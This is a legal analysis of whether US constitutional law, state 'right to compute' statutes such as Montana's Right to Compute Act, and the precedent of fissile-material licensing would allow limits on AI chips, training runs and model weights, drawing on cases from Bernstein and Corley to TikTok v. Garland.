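The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) left the line between these cases unclear. Congress had passed a law that would shut TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control of the American business. TikTok could not point to any earlier ruling that treated a rule about corporate control as a direct restriction on speech. The Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule about non-expressive activity burdens speakers enough to need closer review, and it assumed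 without deciding that this law did. Justice Sotomayor saw no reason to assume it, since she thought earlier cases left no doubt. If a chip owner challenged a limit on computing, neither the owner nor the government could be sure whether a court would apply closer review.

### Is source code speech?

The owner's claim would be stronger if software itself were speech. Three federal appeals courts considered that question between 1999 and 2001, all in cases about encryption.

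As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. The export rules later treated posting such programs on the internet as an export. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine, but she answered that this reasoning would let "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancel all protection for expression. She kept the ruling narrow, however, and wrote that much software is surely not expressive.

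Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mainly a tool. He wrote that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing how it works. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules in his own case, but not argue that they were invalid for everyone.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said that what the code can do matters later, when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. It then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional,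 because the government had just amended them.

The Second Circuit's *Universal v. Corley* (2001) went furthest both in treating code as speech and in allowing limits on it. Film studios had sued a hacker magazine's publisher for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The judges held that instructions count as speech if they convey information a human can understand, even if they are meant for a computer to carry out. They included object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes directly, because experienced programmers can and often do read it. They still upheld the ban on posting DeCSS because a program, unlike a recipe that a cook must read and follow, can work at the click of a mouse, and copies can spread around the world at once. Congress had restricted DeCSS for what it did, as it might restrict skeleton keys engraved with slogans.

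### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher apply these cases to the parts of an AI model separately. People write training algorithms in readable programming languages, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably does not protect weights, because a large model may have trillions of them, nobody discusses them one by one, and they instruct a machine.

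Part of Mark and Scher's argument rests on a misreading of the Ninth Circuit's decision in Bernstein's case. They compare weights to object code and say that the court refused to protect object code. The panel said it had no opinion on object code, because the case involved none and nobody had presented evidence of how cryptographers use it. Of the three courts, only the one in Corley addressed object code, and it was willing to treat it as speech. Mark and Scher also describe Snuffle as a program for finding security flaws, but it was a method of encrypting messages.

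They are right that Bernstein binds no court, but they wrongly attribute this to the government withdrawing the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the first panel's opinion. The larger panel never ruled, because the government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein's lawsuit, describes the outcome on its page *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* as a ruling that source code is protected speech. The first panel did decide that, but because its opinion was withdrawn, a lawyer today would do better to rely on Junger and Corley.

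The best case for protecting weights rests on the interests of the people who receive a model's output. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who notes that the Supreme Court has protected even the speech of foreign propagandists and the dead because living listeners benefit from it. On that reasoning, it would not matter that no human wrote a model's answer. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to write. An advocate of open-weight models could add that a ban on weights would stop this speech before it is produced, as a ban on printing presses would. In *Sorrell v IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court also said that creating and sharing information is speech, and a file of weights is arguably information.

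The reply is that a printing press is not speech either. The court in Corley protected code because programmers can learn from reading each other's code. Researchers study weights but cannot yet read them as a programmer reads a program, and people download weights to run them. Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights is therefore plausible even without their account of Bernstein, though it may become less plausible if researchers learn to read weights.

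How people use a model could also matter. In an earlier case, *Vartuli*, the Second Circuit let the government require registration from the sellers of software that generated signals for trading currency futures. The sellers had told buyers to obey the signals "with no second-guessing", and the judges did not consider signals that people were meant to follow mechanically to be protected speech. A model that carries out tasks on its own, with nobody reading its output, would resemble that software more than it would a book.

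Whether model weights count as speech may matter less to the outcome than either side expects. In Corley, the court agreed with the publisher that code was speech but still ruled against the publisher, because Congress had targeted what the code did. If a court took the same view of weights, the government would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, which is much harder than rational basis review, but it would have a realistic chance.

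### The O'Brien test

Intermediate scrutiny for conduct that also expresses a message comes from *United States v O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien publicly burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a law against destroying draft cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and set four conditions that a law restricting such conduct must meet.

The government must have the constitutional power to pass the law. Congress can regulate trade between the states and carry out treaties, so a federal limit on chips would probably meet this condition. The law must also further an important or substantial interest. In *O'Brien*, the smooth running of the draft was enough, and Mark and Scher note that courts have also accepted highway safety and energy conservation. Preventing mass deaths is more important than any of these. But the government must also show that the harms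 are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would actually reduce them, a rule the Sixth Circuit drew from *Turner Broadcasting v FCC* (1994), a case about cable television.

The government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. Congress wanted O'Brien's draft card kept intact regardless of his views on the war. A limit on chips would meet this condition if its purpose was to prevent cyberattacks or the loss of control over AI systems, but probably not if legislators wanted to stop models from spreading political falsehoods. Rules that depend on what a model can output are harder to classify. Mark and Scher concede that a test for biological weapons instructions would probably involve filtering text by content, which could bring strict scrutiny. A threshold in chips or FLOP, like those in the draft treaty, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the content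 of the model's output.

Finally, the restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to the interest. The Supreme Court has since interpreted this requirement more loosely than the wording suggests, and a law can survive even if a judge can think of a less restrictive measure. In Corley, the judges said it did not matter that the studios could have sued the people who copied films instead of the publisher.

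### TikTok and the prediction of harm

The TikTok ruling shows how lenient intermediate scrutiny can be when the government gives security reasons. Courts had blocked President Trump's 2020 attempt to restrict the app by executive order because it exceeded his statutory powers, so the later law came from Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to that law because one of the government's aims, keeping the data of 170 million American users from China, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. The government also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not decide whether preventing this was an acceptable aim, because it believed Congress would have passed the law just to protect the data.

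TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China already had better ways of getting such information. The Court answered that judges must defer substantially to the predictions of Congress, which often has to act before complete evidence exists. China had spent years gathering data on Americans, so Congress could reasonably infer that it might use TikTok to gather more. The Court cited Turner for this deference too, from the page after the warning about conjectural harms, so both sides in a case about computing could quote that decision.

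The company also proposed alternatives, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with officials for two years. The Court said these did not change its analysis, because the government has latitude in choosing among solutions. But in *McCullen v Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts lost a case over buffer zones around abortion clinics because it had not seriously considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere. If reporting rules or identity checks had worked well in other countries, a government that ignored them could lose too.

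The justices warned against reading much into their TikTok decision, which they issued a week after hearing the argument. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about whether the law escaped strict scrutiny. TikTok's size and its links to a foreign adversary had justified treating it differently from other companies, and an American with a computing cluster at home has neither. The ruling would most help a government that was restricting chip access for companies under Chinese control.

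### Age checks and identity checks

The choice of test decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires commercial websites to check their visitors' ages if at least a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors, and three courts each applied a different test to the law. The trial judge, David Ezra, applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, partly because he saw "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The appeals court upheld the age checks after asking only whether they were rationally related to a legitimate interest, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court upholds Texas pornography age-verification law* (2025). The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and also upheld them, by six to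 three.

Justice Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may check people's ages, and the inconvenience to adults is incidental. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny. Critics at the Cato Institute, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, object that the Court now applies different tests to laws that burden speech and laws that ban it. They find this hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier internet cases.

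Paxton would help a government defend a customer-identity rule, because the law in that case also made people prove who they were before getting access to something. The analogy works only if some group has no right to that access. Sexual material is unusual because it can be lawful for adults but unprotected for children, and no comparable rule divides cloud computing users by age. But foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Court noted in the TikTok case. The government could therefore argue that a rule checking whether large customers are foreign burdens Americans only incidentally.

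Even a reporting rule could raise a free-speech objection, because it makes developers publish statements they might prefer not to make. The appeals court in the Texas case struck down a requirement that the websites display health warnings, ruling that it compelled speech. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts, so a rule requiring incident reports would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that made developers publish the government's opinion of their products.

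### When a permit is a prior restraint

A licensing rule raises a different problem, because requiring permission before people speak is a prior restraint. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. They would have approved it, but he objected to having to ask. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards: a short, fixed time limit on any restraint before a court ruling, quick review by a court, and a requirement that the censor go to court to stop the film and prove the case there. Judges have since disagreed about whether the third safeguard applies to every kind of licence.

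The export rules in Bernstein failed on the first two. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Courts could not review the final decision. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard so vague that it hardly limited them. The Ninth Circuit contrasted these rules with building permits. A city could in theory refuse a permit for a printing plant to punish a newspaper, but such opportunities are rare, so courts wait for evidence of abuse before they intervene.

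In *Thomas v Chicago Park District* (2002), people who wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana challenged a rule that required a permit for park events with more than fifty people. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule. It said that Freedman's safeguards did not apply, because officials were managing park use and did not consider what speakers planned to say. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge review their decisions, so Mark and Scher go too far when they take the case to mean that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards. Chicago's rule listed thirteen grounds for refusal, set a deadline and required officials to give reasons.

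These cases suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the kind of permit. A permit to hold a large cluster looks like a building permit, since it concerns equipment with many uses. If officials granted it according to published rules on size, location and security, the requirement would probably count as a law of general application. A permit to train a model is closer to a permit to speak, at least if training algorithms are protected speech, and officials who judged the proposed model by what it might output would be acting much like censors. A permit to publish a model's code would resemble the scheme in Bernstein. Mark and Scher believe that a licensing system could still survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify refusals.

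China's veto over training runs would make it hard for the draft treaty to meet those conditions. An American judge could order the US government to reconsider a refusal, but could not order China to do so. If the judge regarded training as expression, a foreign veto that no court could review would be hard to defend.

The treaty's limits on research into better training methods would be far more vulnerable in court than its limits on chips. Mark and Scher consider government secrecy orders over AI research a classic prior restraint, meaning a direct prohibition on publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the justices who cast the deciding votes would have allowed a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher find no case in which that standard was clearly met on similar grounds, apart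 from a trial judge's 1979 order against an article on the hydrogen bomb. They doubt that speculative risks would meet it, however large.

### What strict scrutiny demands in practice

If a court decided that a limit on computing targeted speech because of its content, the government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work as well. The government failed to prove this in *Ashcroft v ACLU* (2004). Congress had made it a crime to post commercial material harmful to minors on the web, with a defence for sites that checked visitors' ages. The challengers proposed filtering software that parents could install at home. The government objected that filters miss some material and that many families do not use them. The Supreme Court ruled, by five to four, that an alternative need not be perfect and that the government had not proved filters would be less effective than the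 law. It noted that filters could block foreign sites, which American prosecutors could hardly reach, and that Congress could encourage parents to use them.

Paxton applied a milder test to a law with a similar aim, so Ashcroft is now a better guide to how strict scrutiny works than to when it applies. In a computing case, a challenger might propose publication of safety plans, identity checks at cloud providers or better security at laboratories that make DNA. The government would win this part of the case if it could prove that each would reduce the danger less than a cap on chips would. It would also have to answer the point about foreign sites, since a US cap alone would not stop anyone from training a model abroad. A treaty would give it a better answer. Tamper-resistant devices would help the challenger less than filters did in Ashcroft, because parents could already buy filters in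 2004 and nobody can yet fit these devices to existing chips.

In *Gonzales v O Centro* (2006), the government lost even though Congress had already classified the drug at issue as dangerous. A religious group from Brazil, with about 130 American members, drank a sacramental tea containing the hallucinogen DMT, which federal law bans. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 lets believers claim an exemption unless the government has a compelling reason to apply the law to them in particular and uses the least restrictive means. The government argued that the drug was dangerous in general and that it could not enforce the law if it allowed exceptions. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the government had to show what harm would come from these members' use. Its evidence on their health and on the risk of the drug reaching other users was no stronger than the group's.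 The government had also exempted the religious use of peyote for 35 years, which undermined its claim that exceptions were unworkable.

Officials had also argued that an exemption would breach a United Nations drug treaty. The Court agreed that the treaty covered the tea but noted that the government had offered no evidence of the international consequences of letting the group keep drinking it. So a government could not assume that a chip treaty would settle a case under the same test. Few chip owners could use the 1993 Act, which protects only religious practice, but a legislature can write a demanding test for computing into law, as Montana has done. Under a test like the one in O Centro, a university with twenty chips could require the government to show what danger that particular cluster posed, and citing the general danger of advanced AI would not be enough.

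*Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the main example of a speech restriction that survived demanding review on security grounds. An American group wanted to teach a Kurdish and a Tamil organisation how to resolve disputes peacefully, but the State Department had designated both as terrorist, and federal law prohibited giving them training or expert advice. The Supreme Court said it was applying a stricter test than O'Brien's, because the law restricted the group's speech based on its content, but upheld the ban six to three. The majority accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help could free resources for violence and give the organisations legitimacy, and did not require proof that this teaching would lead to an attack. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not shown how lessons in international law would help anyone commit terrorism.

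Mark and Scher see Humanitarian Law Project as the best precedent for restricting open-weight models, since a dangerous model would also give violent groups something they lacked. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for the loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. But the law in that case covered only help that people gave to designated groups or in coordination with them. Americans could still say what they liked about those groups independently, and the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech in the same way. A developer who puts weights on a public website is not working with any terrorist group, even if one later downloads them.

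## What changes when a state writes a right to compute into law?

An American with seventeen chips who challenges a limit on them can normally expect only rational basis review, unless the limit also burdens speech. A legislature can require stricter review by statute, and Montana was the first state to do so for computing, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed the state's Right to Compute Act, SB 212, on 16 April 2025. A Montana owner can now demand something close to strict scrutiny without first persuading a judge that chips are like a newspaper's paper and ink.

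Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the idea to campaigns over encryption and cryptocurrency. The act's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already steered through a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers to earn digital coins. That law, now in the state code as the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), bars cities and counties from specific actions, such as keeping miners out of industrial zones. The 2025 act instead sets a general standard and leaves judges to decide which rules fail it, so its wording matters a great deal.

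### What the act protects

Under Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the government may restrict the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines these resources as any tools or systems, digital or analog, that help people compute, store, send or use information. This definition clearly covers AI chips and model weights, but it also covers phones and, read literally, filing cabinets.

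The breadth of the act's definition could weaken it. A city that bans drivers from holding a phone restricts the use of a computational resource, and few judges would want to apply strict scrutiny to such a ban. They could read the definition narrowly or apply the test leniently. If they applied it leniently, a government defending a limit on chips would ask for the same leniency.

The act applies to any law, rule, condition, test or permit that restricts the "common or intended use" of the equipment by its owner or the owner's "invitees". Because the list includes permits, the act would cover a licensing rule. "Invitees" might extend the protection to cloud customers, although lawyers normally use the word for people an owner invites onto a property.

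The main clause is also ambiguous. After mentioning restrictions on computing, it adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If this phrase describes every such restriction, an owner only has to show that a rule restricts computing. If it is a condition, the owner must first prove that the rule infringes a constitutional right, and the act adds little to existing law. The legislature's findings at the start of the act support the first reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" without the phrase about infringement.

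The government could try to use the phrase "lawful purposes" to avoid the act. If Montana banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, its lawyers could argue that such training was no longer lawful and had therefore lost the act's protection. That argument would exempt every prohibition from the act, so a court would probably ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the rule under challenge. Under that reading, a fraudster still could not invoke the act.

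### Which interests count

Montana's legislature combined two separate parts of strict scrutiny, the compelling interest and the test for less restrictive measures, in its definition of a compelling interest. The law defines it as an interest "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the government could not achieve "through less restrictive means".

The definition gives four examples. The government may require AI-controlled critical infrastructure facilities to adopt a risk management policy, and it may act against deception and fraud. It may protect people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content, and it may address common-law nuisances from data centres, such as excessive noise. A government lawyer could argue that the legislature has already accepted that no milder measure would be enough in these four cases. A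 challenger would reply that the examples are only aims, and that whether a milder measure exists depends on the particular rule.

The list does not include preventing a catastrophe, but it is open, and a judge is unlikely to find that preventing mass deaths matters less than reducing noise from a data centre. The preamble also helps the government, since it records industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers may pose "a high risk to public health and safety". The government would have more difficulty meeting the requirement that a restriction be *demonstrably* necessary. Fraud has victims and noise can be measured, but the evidence for an AI catastrophe consists largely of forecasts and laboratory tests, and the act gives judges no guidance on how much of that evidence is enough.

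The act imposes one safety duty of its own. Anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator can write the policy after the system is running, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A system counts as critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The bill's title shows that legislators first planned to require "shutdown capabilities" and then replaced that requirement with the policy.

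### Can the act bind a later legislature?

The act covers the state government, counties, cities and towns. It does not limit federal law, because valid federal law overrides state law. If Congress implemented the draft treaty on superintelligence by limiting private clusters to sixteen chips, the Right to Compute Act would give Montanans no defence.

Montana's legislators seem to have meant to bind the legislature as well, since the act applies to laws and to "any branch" of state government. But American courts have long held that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next by ordinary statute. A future Montana legislature that wanted to license AI chips could therefore repeal the act, write an exception to it or pass a law that plainly contradicts it. Congress faced the same problem with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which applies to later federal statutes unless they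 expressly exclude it. Montana's act has no such clause, though a judge might still interpret an unclear later law to be consistent with it.

The findings suggest a way around this by stating that the property and free expression rights in Montana's constitution already include a fundamental right to own and use computational tools. If that is correct, the right binds every future legislature, with or without the act. But courts ultimately decide what the constitution means, and they don't have to accept the legislators' opinion.

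The act therefore matters most for state agencies and local councils, which cannot repeal it. Its main clause, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), is in a chapter of the state code on agency actions that affect private property. Counsel Stack's *Montana § 2-10-202* (2025) lists a nearby section headed "Suit to invalidate state agency action". The act applies the chapter's provisions to the new right, so an owner might be able to sue an agency under that section. The act itself does not provide for damages or legal fees, and no court is known to have applied it.

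The legislature's schedule could make the act more restrictive in practice than its legal status suggests. Montana's legislature normally meets for a few months every two years, and its next regular session begins in January 2027. If a new danger appeared between sessions, agencies and cities would have to respond under the act's demanding test unless the legislature changed it in a special session.

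### Versions in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, offers state legislators a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as "essentially identical" to Montana's law, but the bill omits an important provision, the duty on operators of critical infrastructure. It still lists risk policies for such facilities as a compelling interest, so a state that copied the bill would not be requiring those policies but could do so later.

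New Hampshire legislators tried both a constitutional amendment and a statute. The amendment, CACR 6, provided that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" and barred restrictions that "unreasonably burden" it, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *Bill Text* (2025). It would have needed the approval of two-thirds of voters in November 2026. The New Hampshire General Court's official record, *relating to the right to compute* (2025), shows that a House committee opposed the amendment 17–0 and the full House killed it on 7 January 2026.

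On the same day, the House took up HB 1124, a statutory version with the same lead sponsor, Representative Keith Ammon. The text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) resembles ALEC's model and also lacks the infrastructure duty. It adds privacy as a basis for the right, and it avoids the ambiguity in Montana's main clause by barring any government entity from restricting private computing unless the restriction passes the test.

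A House committee voted 15–0 for HB 1124, and the House passed it on 11 March. Future legislatures could have repealed the bill, and the House rejected a version that would have bound them. In May the Senate sent HB 1124 to interim study, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) records that it did not become law. Cornerstone Action's *HB1124* (2026) reports that 96 of the 108 submissions on the bill opposed it.

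Ohio's HB 392 and South Carolina's H. 4657, both pending in spring 2026, would require risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in March, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The bill's main clause would restrain only state agencies and local governments, which is about as much as an ordinary statute can do.

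The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) would give owners much more help in court. It puts the least restrictive means requirement in the main clause, so the government would have to meet it whatever its aim. People whose rights a government body had violated could sue for damages, legal fees and an order stopping enforcement. The bill would also void conflicting local rules but leave cities their ordinary powers over zoning and noise. In February, a House committee postponed the bill to the next session, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1521* (2026).

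### The arguments for and against

Supporters chiefly want to shift the burden of proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that under a right to compute innovators are "innocent until proven guilty". That is a fair description of Montana's act as it applies to cities and agencies. A Montana city could no longer rely on a court to supply a justification for its rule. It would have to prove that the rule was necessary, and it would lose if a milder rule would work. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, the Montana think tank where the bill originated, argued that AI rules could hurt start-ups and open-source models. Small developers would benefit most from the shift because they can least afford to comply with rules that may prove pointless.

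Barkley and Chinault, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, argue that the state should punish harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone. They imagine a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server, and they see California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a step in that direction. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans, but not to apply for a licence. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, far beyond any home server. Barkley and Chinault accept that the bill was aimed at the largest developers and object mainly to the precedent. That concern has some basis, because the draft treaty on superintelligence sets its limits far lower.

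They also fear rules that would force people to rely on large cloud companies. The sixteen-chip limit could do that to owners of bigger clusters, but Congress would impose it, and no state's right to compute would stop it. The safeguards are also slightly weaker than Barkley and Chinault suggest. They cite Montana's act as an example of a law that protects computing while requiring risk policies and human oversight of critical infrastructure, but Montana requires only the risk policy.

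In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that override local ones, objects that nobody has an absolute right to do anything. She says her right to compute ends where the government has "legitimate" reasons to regulate, such as protecting minors or shielding older people from scams. The right in Montana's act is not absolute, and the act's list of compelling interests includes fraud and harm to minors from deepfakes. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, cited the same exceptions in New Hampshire's bill when it called the bill "not a shield for bad actors". Zellers and the act's supporters disagree about whether a legitimate reason should be enough, as under rational basis review, or whether the government should need a compelling one.

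The comparison with free speech is weaker. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) compares these laws to the way free speech and a free press protect civic life, and Ammon ranked his amendment with press freedom and the right to bear arms. But constitutional rights protect unpopular people from the legislature, and a statute cannot do that if the legislature can repeal it. The listed exceptions also mostly cover rules that voters would like anyway. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that safety rules for the most advanced models are very unlikely to interfere with protected speech. If that is right, Montana's finding that free expression already includes a right to compute looks doubtful. The statute would still work, because a legislature may protect an activity more strongly than the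 constitution requires.

Critics also worry that safety rules would stall in court, but supporters' testimony suggests that disputes in the near term are more likely to be about data centres. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) welcomed the bill as a check on data-centre moratoriums and discriminatory energy rules. It also argued for narrowing the nuisance exception, so that a town could not approve a data centre and then call it a nuisance after an election. A town worried about electricity bills might find that higher bills don't count as a nuisance, and would then have to show that lower bills were an interest of the highest order.

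The worry is better founded for state rules against catastrophic risk. An agency could not defend a permit requirement for large training runs just by showing that the danger was plausible. It would need evidence that the requirement was necessary and that published safety plans or customer checks would not be enough. Even a well-designed rule could spend years in litigation, and a small state agency might decide not to attempt one.

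## How is private possession of fissile material licensed?

The US government has required permission to hold plutonium or enriched uranium since 1946. The control began as a state monopoly, which Congress relaxed in 1954 and again in 1964. Holders have hardly ever asked a court to make the government justify the requirement. A Montana agency that wanted to require permits for large computers, by contrast, would have to prove that nothing milder would work.

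### From monopoly to private ownership

The U.S. Congress created the monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural share of the isotope uranium-235. Previous owners were entitled to just compensation and could keep holding the material with permission. The Commission also had to own every plant that made the material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a weapon within a reasonable time.

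Legislators explained at the start of the Act that the bomb's military significance was "evident", but that they could not tell how atomic energy would affect civilian life and so expected to revise the law. They also wanted private research to continue, so the Commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent work, provided that no applicant received enough for a bomb. It had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Ordinary uranium and thorium, which the Act called source materials, could stay in private hands, but owners needed a licence to transfer them after mining unless the Commission considered the quantity unimportant.

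In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) said it was time to draw on private industry's initiative and resources, and eventually to relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of commercial nuclear power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors under licence, but not own the fuel. Congress declared it "essential to the common defense and security" that the United States hold title to all special nuclear material, the Act's new name for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Reactor operators therefore leased their fuel from the government.

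Ten years later the U.S. Congress (1964) deleted that finding and ended the monopoly through the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. Johnson's *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Cost was again a factor, since the government might otherwise have had three or four billion dollars tied up in reactor fuel by 1980, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965). Private ownership became optional at once and compulsory for power-reactor fuel after June 1973. The Commission expected buying the fuel to add slightly to the cost of electricity at first.

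Under the 1964 Act, the government gave up title to fissile material but kept control of it, "whether owned by the Government or others". Nobody could own or possess the material without a licence, and the Commission had to refuse a licence if granting it would harm national security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

This history suggests that judges can miss less restrictive alternatives at the necessity step. A judge reviewing government ownership in 1955 would almost certainly have deferred to Congress's formal finding that it was essential. Yet within a decade Congress and the Commission agreed that licensing could protect the public without it. The industry had grown in the meantime, so the finding may have been reasonable when Congress made it. But legislators, not judges, discovered that licensing was enough, and they looked for an alternative largely because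 ownership was expensive.

### What an applicant must show

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress has amended many times, is still the main statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued the licences since 1975, although most states now license small holdings under agreements with it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months, so some details may be changing.

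Applicants are mostly fuel companies, reactor operators, universities and hospitals. They must tell the NRC who they are, whether foreigners control them, what material they want and how much, where they will keep it and how they will use it. The NRC checks whether their staff have the right training and experience, and whether their equipment and procedures will protect health and property. It may also examine their finances. People whose interests a licence would affect can ask for a hearing, and the courts can review the result.

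Unusually, the rules treat owning special nuclear material separately from holding it. A general licence, which applies without an application, lets anyone own any amount but does not let them take delivery. An investor could therefore buy a tonne of enriched uranium and leave it at a licensed plant, but would need a specific licence to take possession of even a few grams.

### How duties rise with quantity

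Reporting and record-keeping start at one gram, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Security duties depend on how useful the material would be to someone who wanted a weapon, and they fall into three categories. The highest applies to a "formula quantity" of strategic material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. The NRC's *Formula quantity* gives the calculation that adds the different materials together:

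grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A total of 5,000 or more puts the holder in Category I. Someone with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium has a total of 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, and so is in Category I even though neither material reaches the limit alone. Without the formula, a company could avoid the strictest duties by keeping a little less than the limit of each.

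| Category | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 at lower enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (formula quantity) | 5,000 g or more | 2,000 g or more | None |
| II (moderate strategic significance) | More than 1,000 g | More than 500 g | 10,000 g or more, enriched to between 10% and 20% |
| III (low strategic significance) | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | More than 1,000 g between 10% and 20%, or 10,000 g or more below 10% |

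A Category III holder must keep the material in an area with controlled access, watch for intruders and arrange for someone to respond to them. A Category II holder must also screen people before letting them in unescorted, and randomly search vehicles and packages leaving the area. A Category I site needs an armed response team, and its workers need federal background checks before they can access the material.

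Separate limits concern accidents. Under the eCFR, more than 700 grams of uranium-235 or 450 grams of plutonium counts as a critical mass for certain safety rules, which require fuel plants to analyse in detail what could go wrong. The security rules also cover air shipments of more than 20 grams of plutonium, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

### Leaving harmless holdings alone

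The NRC regulates source material much more lightly, because natural uranium and thorium can't be used in a weapon without further industrial-scale processing. It exempts unrefined ore and any mixture or alloy with less than 0.05% uranium and thorium by weight. It also exempts certain everyday products, within limits, including thorium gas mantles, welding rods, some camera lenses and old tableware with a uranium glaze, which collectors can own without a permit or any reporting.

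For quantities above the exemptions, another general licence lets firms, schools, hospitals and public agencies hold up to 7 kilograms of uranium and thorium without applying, of which up to 1.5 kilograms may be powder, liquid or gas. They may receive up to 70 kilograms a year, including up to 7 kilograms in those forms. This licence doesn't cover private individuals, so a hobbyist has to rely on the exemptions or apply for a specific licence.

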